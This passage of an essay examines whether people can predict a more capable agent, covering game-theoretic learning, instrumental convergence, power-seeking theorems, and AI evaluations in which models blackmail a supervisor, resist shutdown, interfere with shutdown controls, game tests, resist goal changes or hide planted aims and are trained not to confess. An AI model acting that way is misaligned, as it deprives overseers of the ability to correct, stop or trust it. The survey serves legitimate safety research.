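An earlier paper, Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), suggested that rational players would learn to predict each other. It considers players who know their own payoffs, start with private beliefs about how the other will play, and update those beliefs by the rules of probability. A strategy is a complete plan of what to do after every possible sequence of moves. If each player's beliefs give positive probability to the strategy the other is really using, a condition Kalai and Lehrer call a "grain of truth", both eventually predict the rest of the game accurately and play a Nash equilibrium.

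A can learn B's pattern even if he starts out thinking it very unlikely. Suppose B alternates between heads and tails, and A at first gives this a one-in-a-million chance and otherwise believes she is tossing a coin. Each day that fits the pattern doubles the odds in its favour, because a coin would fit only half the time. After 20 days, A thinks the pattern is about as likely as the coin, and after 30 days about a thousand times as likely.

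A will respond to the pattern in B's past play, and B will respond to that. A's beliefs must include the strategy that B will choose given her beliefs about A, and those beliefs must include the strategy that A will choose. Foster and Young give an example where this fails. Suppose each player believes the other is tossing a bent coin and tries to learn how bent it is. On any given day, each player's estimate makes one face look slightly better, so each player shows that face for certain. As the estimates change, each shows heads on some days and tails on others. Neither is tossing a coin, so neither player's beliefs gave any probability to what the other is doing.

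Nachbar showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) that in many repeated games, if players' beliefs are diverse enough in a sense he defines, each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain they would not play. He extended the result to a large class of games in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003).

The condition is easier to meet in other games. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replied that players need to be able to learn only the optimal strategies, not every strategy they consider possible. He shows that they can do this in an important class of games, including those in which players want to coordinate. Unlike Holmes and Moriarty, two drivers choosing which side of the road to use both benefit from being predictable.

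### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, constructed a large set of strategies that meets Kalai and Lehrer's condition even for opponents like these. They had to deal with the regress that troubled Holmes, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

They avoid the regress with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device, of a kind used in the theory of computation, that any program can consult. A program can ask the oracle whether the chance that some program will print 1 is above a given figure, and the oracle answers without running that program. It must answer correctly unless the chance exactly equals the figure, in which case it may answer at random.

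This freedom lets the oracle handle a program that always does the opposite of its forecast. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to print 1 than 0, then prints whichever the oracle says is less likely. A fixed answer would always be false, as "left" and "right" both were for the opponent who did the opposite of what he heard. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the chance that the program prints 1 is exactly 50 percent, and the oracle is then allowed to answer randomly. An oracle that gives consistent answers about every program at once exists, although the proof is not simple.

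Leike and colleagues consider the set of all strategies that programs can follow with the oracle's help. The set includes every strategy an ordinary program can follow, and a best reply for a player who is unsure which strategy in the set the other is using. When two moves are equally good, the player follows the oracle's answer, which may be random. Each player can therefore give some probability to the other's real strategy, as Kalai and Lehrer require.

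Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, supplied a proof for Kalai and Lehrer's own setting, which they say the 2016 paper had not correctly set out. If the players know they are playing matching pennies and care mainly about the present, they come to choose heads or tails at close to even odds. Each learns to predict the other's odds, but neither gains an advantage.

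Players who don't know what game they are in can get stuck playing badly. In an example from Leike and colleagues, A wins whenever the two players' coins match. A repeats heads, heads, tails forever and B always shows heads, so A wins two days in three. B could win every day by showing the opposite of A's pattern, and A could win every day by always showing heads. Neither tries, because both started out almost certain that if they changed they would never win again. Thompson sampling avoids this. Each player occasionally picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the more probable ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. Players who do this end up close to an equilibrium.

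Wyeth and colleagues explain why this doesn't contradict the impossibility results. Nachbar's theorem requires that whenever players consider a randomised strategy, they also consider a deterministic one that uses only moves the randomised one makes fairly often. The oracle-based strategies don't meet this condition. Foster and Young's theorem requires payoffs that can take any value in a continuous range, which the new construction doesn't allow. The oracle also determines how to count programs that never finish, which gives it enough influence over players' beliefs to make heads and tails worth exactly the same to them, an outcome that has probability zero in Foster and Young's game.

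Both players have to consult the same oracle, however, and Wyeth and colleagues admit that this is hard to justify. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Two enemies who have only watched each other have no such shared source. An ordinary program can approximate such an oracle by revising its answers until they settle, but it cannot detect when they have settled. The construction shows that mutual prediction is consistent in principle, but it gives little reason to think that a record of past moves would produce it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the idea to agents that predict a whole world containing other agents like themselves, and also relies on an oracle whose existence has to be proved.

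### Watching a capable agent

People can learn a capable agent's habits by watching it make many similar decisions, as loan applicants learn a bank's rule, provided the agent doesn't adapt to them. If it does adapt, and its interests are opposed to theirs, a longer record may not help them predict it. If Moriarty chased Holmes a hundred times, Holmes would change his behaviour in many of those chases because of what Moriarty did in the one before. Past behaviour alone therefore can't support the claim that opponents will always anticipate a capable agent.

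A long plan that depends on predicting regulators or rival firms is vulnerable if they are adapting to the agent and it has only their past behaviour to go on. Keeping its forecasts secret wouldn't solve this, because Foster and Young's players face the same difficulty even though they never tell each other anything.

The theorem gives human opponents only limited reassurance, because it shows that someone fails to predict, and it could be them every time. It also assumes that both sides reason perfectly, which people do not. Wyeth and colleagues point out that someone whose opponent at rock, paper, scissors usually plays rock would naturally choose paper instead of picking at random. An agent that had studied enough people might find many such habits and exploit them, while its own choices stayed hard to predict.

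Foster and Young's players fail because they don't know what the treats are worth to each other. If each knew the other's tastes, they could work out an equilibrium. In the example, A would show heads with a chance of 41 in 74, because those odds make heads and tails equally good choices for B. B could calculate the odds from her own tastes, but she still wouldn't know which face he was about to show.

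## Guessing the aims of a more capable agent

Opponents who can't follow the forecaster's theory, run a copy of her or learn her habits may still know what she wants. Moriarty can see that Holmes wants to get away alive without having a theory of pursuits. If Holmes is much cleverer than Moriarty, Moriarty won't be able to work out from this which station to go to, but he may be able to predict a good deal about how the chase will end.

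### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

Someone who could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as it did by making the predicted moves. A weaker player therefore can't always predict Deep Blue's moves, just as he can't always predict Stockfish's. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that the stronger the program is, the surer he can be of the result and the less sure of the next move. Yudkowsky calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An editor once rejected Vinge's attempt at a story about superhuman intelligence, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

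*Vingean uncertainty*, a page on the AI reference site Arbital, uses a thought experiment to separate forecasting an agent's moves from forecasting the outcome. At each turn, a chess player writes down a probability for each of Deep Blue's possible moves. If there are 20 legal moves and he has no idea which it will choose, he gives each 5 percent. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the probabilities he wrote down. His forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue probably has some advantage he missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

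He therefore has to base his forecast of the result on knowing what Deep Blue selects its moves to achieve and how well it selects them, not on his forecasts of the moves.

The rules of chess settle the players' aim, but outside games opponents usually have to infer it. Arbital suggests that opponents may be surer of an agent's intermediate strategies than of its final goal. For example, someone who found an alien machine could recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way of carrying electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. Opponents can also work backwards from results. If an agent's seemingly unrelated actions all had consequences that fit one short description, opponents might expect more consequences of that kind.

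Vingean uncertainty can disappear in a simple, closed domain, where the weaker side may already know the best play. Even a far more intelligent player can't surprise someone who has mastered noughts and crosses. Similarly, a very capable forecaster with only one good option is easy to anticipate.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

Opponents with comparable ability and enough time can recompute the forecasts themselves, so they have less need to guess the forecaster's aims. The forecasting ability of AI systems relative to people changed quickly during 2026. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that people still forecast better than AI. It projected that AI would overtake its general community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

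In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development.

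These results are better evidence that AI roughly matches top human forecasters than that it beats them. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. It says the wide margins of error fit parity better than an AI lead. The people who enter the Metaculus Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent analyses, found that professionals were still ahead of individual bots on Metaculus's own leaderboard.

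Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better than individuals. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

Its other complaint is more relevant to secrecy. In an earlier test, researchers showed the language model GPT-4.5 prediction-market prices, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. When the Financial Times tested an AI system on American interest-rate decisions, it did no better than the market and relied heavily on trackers of market prices. Opponents can estimate such a system's forecasts by looking up the market price, without access to its program.

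A plan that depends on how people will react needs harder, conditional forecasts, such as whether regulators will step in if a company buys its main rival. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers tested AI systems about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists thought the systems had improved since then but still trailed the best humans.

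Even an accurate conditional forecast may not help someone choose an action. Suppose voters tend to elect a certain party when the economy is already doing badly. "If the party wins, the economy will be weak" may then be a good forecast, although electing the party does no harm. An agent choosing between actions needs to know what each one would cause. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing the ability to predict such effects with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same position with one thing changed. AI forecasts several years ahead are almost untested because competent AI forecasters are too new.

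On short-range public questions, people can probably still reproduce much of what a capable AI would conclude, especially if they have AI systems of their own. Such systems are cheap. The Texan who won the Metaculus Cup spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot.

Speed is a bigger obstacle for people without such help. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting firm, estimates that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take its author a week. An opponent who works out a few of the AI's forecasts by hand may get them right, but will usually finish too late to act. If AI systems also become much more accurate than people, unaided opponents won't be able to reproduce these forecasts at all, and the agent's aims will be one of the few things they can still reason from.

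### Means that serve many aims

Opponents may not know a more capable agent's aims. They could still predict some of its behaviour if agents with very different final aims would want many of the same means, a thesis known as *instrumental convergence*.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies present "unless explicitly counteracted". In his view, they would try to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, and almost all of them would also protect their goals from modification.

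Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued more generally that some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He paired this with the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. On that view, a very intelligent agent need not be kind or curious, and might care only about calculating the digits of pi.

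Bostrom's arguments about self-preservation, keeping goals unchanged and acquiring resources apply to this agent. If someone switches it off, it calculates no more digits, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own existence. (Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy.) If engineers changed its goal to counting grains of sand, it would stop calculating digits, so its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change, even though it would be content with the new goal afterwards. More computers would let it calculate more digits, so it has a reason to acquire them.

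An agent with a modest goal may still have reason to acquire resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less assurance than the last, but the agent has reason to continue as long as checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

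Bostrom also lists exceptions that matter to opponents who rely on the thesis. An agent might change its own goals if others could see them and would then trust it enough to make a deal. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Agents that compete with others of similar power may give up more to get extra resources than they gain from them. Bostrom thought nobody yet fully understood how powerful rivals would affect an agent's reasons for pursuing these aims.

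He warned that even where the reasons apply, they don't make behaviour easy to predict. Opponents can expect the agent to pursue the convergent means, but they can't foresee its specific actions. A 2014 post on the site of IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, concludes that convergent sub-goals make superintelligent AIs only "slightly more predictable from a human standpoint".

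### Design, inheritance and convergent reasons

Convergent reasons are one of three grounds that Bostrom gives for predicting what a superintelligence, an agent far more capable than any human, will do. Another is design. If its designers succeed in giving it a stable goal, people can predict that it will pursue that goal. They may be able to predict this before it exists if they know who will build it and what those people want.

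This basis for guessing is weakest for an AI that hides its intentions from its own developers, since they have presumably failed to give it the goals they intended. But knowing how it was trained can still help in guessing its aims. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value collecting keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Anyone who knew how it had been trained could have listed key-collecting among the aims it might have picked up.

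Bostrom's remaining basis for predicting an agent's aims is inheritance. An AI made by copying a human brain in detail might keep that person's motives, though the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. Developers instead train today's leading systems on huge amounts of human writing, and one might hope the systems inherit human values that way.

Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange is some evidence that the model understands human values, but poor evidence of what it would pursue. A system hiding a dangerous aim would give the same answer, and Thorstad notes that such a system would gain nothing by telling people its plans.

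Only one of the three grounds, convergent reasons, requires no detailed knowledge of how the agent came about. Bostrom adds that this ground is more useful for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to recognise what would help them.

### The power-seeking theorem

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from informal examples. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, first posted in 2019 and published in 2021. Their agent moves among a finite set of states, each with a reward, and follows whichever policy collects the most reward.

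In their standard example, the agent can shut down, enter a room on its left or enter one on its right, and it can't come back. It could remain for ever in any of four states: shutdown, one state in the left room and two in the right room.

Suppose the agent cares about its average reward over an endless future, and these four states are assigned the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4, one each. Shutdown gets the 4 in only a quarter of the possible assignments. In the rest, the agent does better by going to the state with the 4 and staying there. The option of moving back and forth inside a room can only add reasons to enter it, so avoiding shutdown is best in at least three quarters of the assignments.

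Turner and colleagues originally proved that the share is at least half. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised this lower bound to three quarters for this example and added that the share could be far larger in richer environments. In the arcade game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

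The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the map. Suppose that every future available after the second action matches, once the states are relabelled, some future available after the first. Then, for any assignment of rewards, at least as many reshufflings of those rewards favour the first action as favour the second. After shutdown, the only future is one in which the agent stays shut down, so most alternatives contain a relabelled copy of it. The paper defines an agent's *power* in a state as roughly the reward it could expect to earn from there on, averaged over the rewards it might have. States with more options give more power in the same majority sense.

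Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), traces the tendency to seek power to symmetries in the environment, which arise in many environments where someone can shut the agent down or destroy it. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent fears death or enjoys control, but it does assume that rewards attach to states and add up over time, and that the agent always finds the best policy. Turner uses optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents.

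The theorem also counts possible reward functions without estimating how likely each one is. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but do not prove it. Experiments are needed to find out whether existing AI systems resist shutdown.

### Objections and replies

Thorstad argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, and that many agents will therefore pursue it. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Fears of catastrophe depend on an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowered humanity.

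He then tests the theorem by supposing that designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has 12 states and the two rooms have three between them, the highest card falls in Dreamland in 12 deals out of 15, so most ways of dealing out the rewards now favour going there.

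If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, designers could make capable agents harmless by showing them Dreamland. It is more natural to think that an intelligent agent would see that all these states are much the same and value them alike. But then we can predict little about what agents will do from the number of states, and the argument that they will avoid shutdown depended on that number.

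Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its actual values, not on reshuffled versions of them. Suppose a man gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he was not close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of reshufflings that favour crime, without making him noticeably more likely to commit a crime.

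Another critic, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, accepts that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. Thorstad reports that Gallow doubts this would lead them to disempower people, because a world with fewer agents also has fewer options for dealing with them. Gallow also argues that defining power as an ability to pursue one's ends with no downsides makes it useful to every agent, but that the claim then becomes uninteresting.

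In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, and defends part of the thesis. He drops the map of rewards and lets the agent rank final outcomes in any way. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he draws the ranking at random from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance.

One position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same prospects and more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the extra prospects extend the range in every direction, as those from a general-purpose resource like money roughly do, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Surviving usually gives an agent more power than being destroyed, because a surviving agent can do nothing, which leads to about the same prospects as being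 destroyed, or it can do other things.

Most real choices involve giving up some options to gain others, and in those cases the thesis often yields no prediction. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a 50 percent chance and leave the rest at about 17 percent each. The table shows the agent's chance of being satisfied in each position.

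| What the agent wants | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Anything except one disaster | 100% | 83% |
| Only one particular outcome | 33% | 50% |

If an opponent knows that the agent wants power but not which of these two kinds of aim it has, the opponent can't tell which position the agent will choose. Tarsney proves that no definition of power removes this difficulty, because any power ranking that covers every choice will sometimes fail to predict what agents with unknown goals are likely to do.

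He finds the thesis most informative about an agent that could achieve nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Opponents can therefore guess most reliably about the agent they are least able to stop. Such power would appeal to an agent with almost any aim, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. The thesis may predict fairly little in a world of many strong rivals, like the present one.

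Power is also not always gained at someone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend then has complete power over the toppings without anyone losing anything.

To guess a hidden plan, opponents only need some means to be more likely than others, which is a weaker claim than the argument for catastrophe requires. But Thorstad's objection still applies, because the theorem doesn't give the probability of each aim, and estimating that takes knowledge of how the agent learned its values. In practice, opponents therefore have to rely on Bostrom's first ground and on the details of how developers trained the system. If the critics are right, people have less reason to expect a capable AI to seek power over them and are also less able to guess the plans of one that does.

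### What a correct guess is worth

In a made-up example, an intruder will attack one of 20 targets, and its opponents can guard two. If both sides choose at random, the intruder succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the opponents work out the intruder's aims, they may realise that only five of the targets would be any use to it. They then guard two of those five, and if both sides choose at random among the five, the intruder's chance of success drops to 60 percent.

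| Targets that fit its aims | Chance a guard is in the right place | Intruder succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% |

The intruder is still more likely to succeed than to fail when its opponents know its aims and have cut the list to five. But a guess like this matters more for a long plan. A plan that needs five separate successes works about 59 percent of the time if each has a 90 percent chance, and about 8 percent of the time if each has a 60 percent chance.

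The guess also has to be reliable. If the guards give it only a 25 percent chance of being right, they catch the intruder 0.25 × 0.4, or 10 percent, of the time. They would do as well by ignoring it, since five targets chosen at random would also include the right one a quarter of the time. Below 25 percent, they would do worse by relying on it.

### Aim, means, method and moment

Opponents can know an agent's aim without knowing the means it will use, and can know both without knowing its exact method or when it will act. If an AI's aim is to calculate more digits of pi, its means is more computing power. To get it, the AI might steal a password at a company that rents out computers, or persuade a customer to lend it an account, and it might act tonight or next year. Instrumental convergence helps opponents guess the means even when the aim is unclear, but it helps little with predicting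 method or timing, where a more capable agent has the most room to surprise them.

A good guess can be useless if either is missing. If the guards have narrowed the list to five targets but can stand watch only one night in ten, they will be at the right target on the right night 4 percent of the time. The intruder then succeeds 96 percent of the time, more often than it did against guards who knew nothing about its aims but watched every night. Guards at the front door also can't stop an intruder who comes through the roof.

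How much it matters that opponents can't predict an agent's method depends on whether their defence has to match it. In chess it does, so a player gains little from knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win. But nobody can open a time-locked bank vault before nine in the morning, whatever the robbers' plan. A company could similarly cap the computing power that any one account can use, which would hinder many ways of acquiring more, including some the company hasn't thought of. Opponents who know only what resources an agent will seek can take measures like these in advance, although a clever enough agent may find a way around them.

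An agent whose aims are easy to guess may also respond by choosing unexpected means. The figure of 60 percent assumed that the other 15 targets were worthless to the intruder. Suppose instead that each is worth 80 percent as much to it as one of its five favourites. If the guards watch only the favourites, attacking one has a 60 percent chance of success, so it is worth 0.6 of a favourite's value on average. Attacking any of the others gives the intruder 0.8 for certain, so the guards' correct guess about its preferences leads it to attack a target they aren't watching.

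The guards can allow for this by choosing their positions at random, so that each favourite has a guard about 24 percent of the time and each of the other targets about 5 percent. The intruder can then expect about 0.76 whichever target it chooses, compared with 0.9 if the guards had no idea what it wanted. Knowing its aims still helps the guards, but less than half as much as when it had no good substitutes.

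Those figures also assume that the guards have a complete list of targets. Bostrom warned that a superintelligence might pursue predictable goals through extremely clever and counterintuitive plans, perhaps using undiscovered physical effects. If the intruder finds an unguarded twenty-first target worth more than 0.76 to it, it will go there.

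## Evidence from AI systems on guessing hidden aims

Researchers can use existing AI systems to check how well outsiders guess an agent's aims. If instrumental convergence holds, capable systems should tend to resist being switched off and to gather resources they don't need for their work. Some studies test for this behaviour, and others deliberately hide a tendency in a model and measure how often an investigator finds it.

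### Blackmail and shutdown

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported serious misconduct by its own and other companies' models in invented scenarios. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes one in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

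This fits instrumental convergence, but the emails contained both the threat and a way to remove it. A model that takes the scene for fiction may just be playing the part the story seems to require. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) lists this kind of role-play among the reasons safety tests may not show how a model behaves in normal use.

Later work found much less blackmail. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the scenario, along with one about leaking confidential files to a competitor. None of the 48 responses included the harmful action, though some broke off while the model was still reasoning towards what looked like a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

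Developers can train models against a published scenario. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people after training on similar made-up scenarios, but it still misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic also cut the rate of misconduct in these tests to zero by training on a small set of conversations in which the model advises users about ethical dilemmas. Those conversations look much less like the tests, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to other situations.

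*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers. Instrumental convergence gives no obvious reason to expect a model to coach whistleblowers. Opponents who read the 2025 study and prepared for blackmail could therefore be guarding against the wrong behaviour a year later.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, tested shutdown more directly. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and had them run a command to get each new one. Partway through, they told the models that the next use of the command would shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered more questions in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

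Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 2 percent in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Resistance in Grok 4 fell to 67 percent when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interrupted its work, and to 2 percent when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then added to the strongest instruction that the way to shut down was to keep asking for the next problem, and none of the three leading models they tested resisted. Resistance also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself would have had more reason to resist after hearing that. The models were more likely trying to finish their assigned work and unsure which instruction took priority.

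Instrumental convergence can explain the original result, but a model that cared only about finishing its maths problems would have resisted shutdown no matter how clear the instruction was. The models may have had other aims that outweighed finishing, such as doing what people want, just as Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing a bank. He adds that nothing harmful was at stake in the experiment and that, once the instructions were clearer, the problem was largely limited to one of the thirteen models.

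*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to judge whether a better system should replace the one in use. Models cast as the system in use tended to favour keeping themselves when the replacement was only slightly better, and some accepted replacement as the gap grew. When cast as the replacement, most preferred themselves if they were better by any margin. An opponent might therefore see this preference only in close decisions, where the choice could also have an innocent explanation.

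### Power-seeking in ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built seven office tasks without dramatic threats. In one, an agent must finish its analyses before the company retires the computer it is using. It can request an extension through the official process or interfere with the shutdown controls. Agents took shortcuts like interfering with the controls in 5.1 percent of 1,680 runs across ten models.

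Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those cases. They took the shortcut in about 17 percent of their runs, compared with about 2 percent for the other eight models. An opponent would therefore learn more from knowing which model he faced than from a general claim about capable agents.

Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, but telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, similarly describes agents that occasionally altered the board in their own favour when playing chess against Stockfish, especially after being told that they could not win by normal play. Opponents who know when an agent has run out of legitimate options therefore have some idea of when to expect a shortcut.

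Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put seven models in charge of a computer system and gave them 2,800 tasks. In some conditions, they warned each model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests. A model counted as seeking power if, for example, it gave itself permanent access while setting up an account for someone else. After correcting for errors in the automated grading, they estimated that models sought power in zero to about 5 percent of cases, depending on the model.

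Other misconduct was more pronounced, including gaming the tests and resisting changes to the model's goals. Azarm and colleagues do not count resistance to goal changes as power-seeking, although Omohundro and Bostrom both expected agents to protect their goals. The low figures for power-seeking therefore leave out one of the aims the thesis predicts.

These rates measure behaviour, and *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) points out that observing such behaviour does not establish that a model has a corresponding internal goal, or that it would act the same way elsewhere. A forecaster could still use the rates to predict what a system will do in similar situations without knowing its goals, but they are less reliable for predicting a long plan in a situation nobody has tested.

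### Searching for hidden behaviour

Researchers can measure how well investigators find a hidden tendency by planting one in a model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, and later researchers reused several of their techniques on a larger scale. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. They then trained the models not to confess.

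The investigator was an AI, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Its success rate was 35.5 percent with ordinary conversation alone and 58 percent with its best tool. That tool used another model to write many different openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant.

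Habits that appeared in everyday answers, such as flattery, were easy to find. The investigator identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. Tools for reading a model's internal activity helped less than the best questioning tools. They improved results on some of the easier models but made little difference on most of the harder ones.

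How easily the behaviour could be found depended heavily on how the models had learned it. The best tool found it in more than 80 percent of attempts on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less with models trained on example conversations that showed the behaviour, and hardly at all once those models had also had the stronger training against confession. An AI that picked up an aim through practice would probably resemble the models trained on examples, so the lower success rates are likely the better guide to how hard its aim would be to find.

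Even a successful investigation has limited use, because someone defending against the model would not know which of the ten guesses was right. However, Haiku 4.5 is a small model by 2026 standards, and a stronger investigator might do better. Planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than aims that arise by accident.

### Whether a model knows itself better than outsiders do

Scriven's forecaster could beat an opponent if she had information he didn't know about. An AI would have this kind of advantage if it could predict its own behaviour better than anyone watching it could.

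Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same examples, then asked both to predict the first model's behaviour in new cases, such as whether its answer would be an even or an odd number. The first model was usually more accurate, even when the second was more capable. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it.

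The advantage in self-prediction appeared only on simple tasks. Models struggled to predict features of longer outputs, such as stories, and a long plan is more like a story than a single number. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes models as better at modelling themselves than other models are at modelling them. It attributes this to the concepts they have learned, and does not interpret the results as evidence that they observe their own thinking.

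Later results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models, even stronger models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used two small models to repeat Binder and colleagues' comparison on predicting how a model's answers would change. It found that each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

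Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran the broadest comparison, covering twelve model configurations and nine tests of behaviour such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure. They scored the predictions by their correlation with how often the model behaved that way in different situations, where 1 means the predictions tracked the differences perfectly and 0 means they didn't track them at all.

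| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model describes itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model describes capable AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models describe themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

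Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI systems in general. The most capable models did no better at this than smaller ones. Models also gave more flattering answers about themselves, understating harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points compared with their answers about a generic agent.

The best prediction in the table was made without consulting the model, which is partly good news for outsiders. But it worked best where models behave alike. The correlation was 0.89 for gaming a task's scoring and −0.09 for one set of tests of whether agents follow a company's policies. Models differed a lot on those tests, and their predictions about themselves did little better, with a correlation of 0.11. Outsiders are therefore likely to do worst with a system whose behaviour is unusual.

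These tests measure habits, and a model with a secret plan might still know things about that plan that no outsider could learn from other models. An outsider can also run the model on similar invented situations. This worked poorly on average, with a correlation of 0.14, but on tests of serious misconduct by agents the correlation was 0.56, the highest of the fifteen methods.

### Copies that recognise a test

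A copy of an AI is sure to match the original only if it has the same inputs. An opponent who wants to know what the AI will do next month doesn't have next month's inputs, so he has to invent a situation for the copy. If the copy can tell the situation is invented, it may not do what the original will do in the real one.

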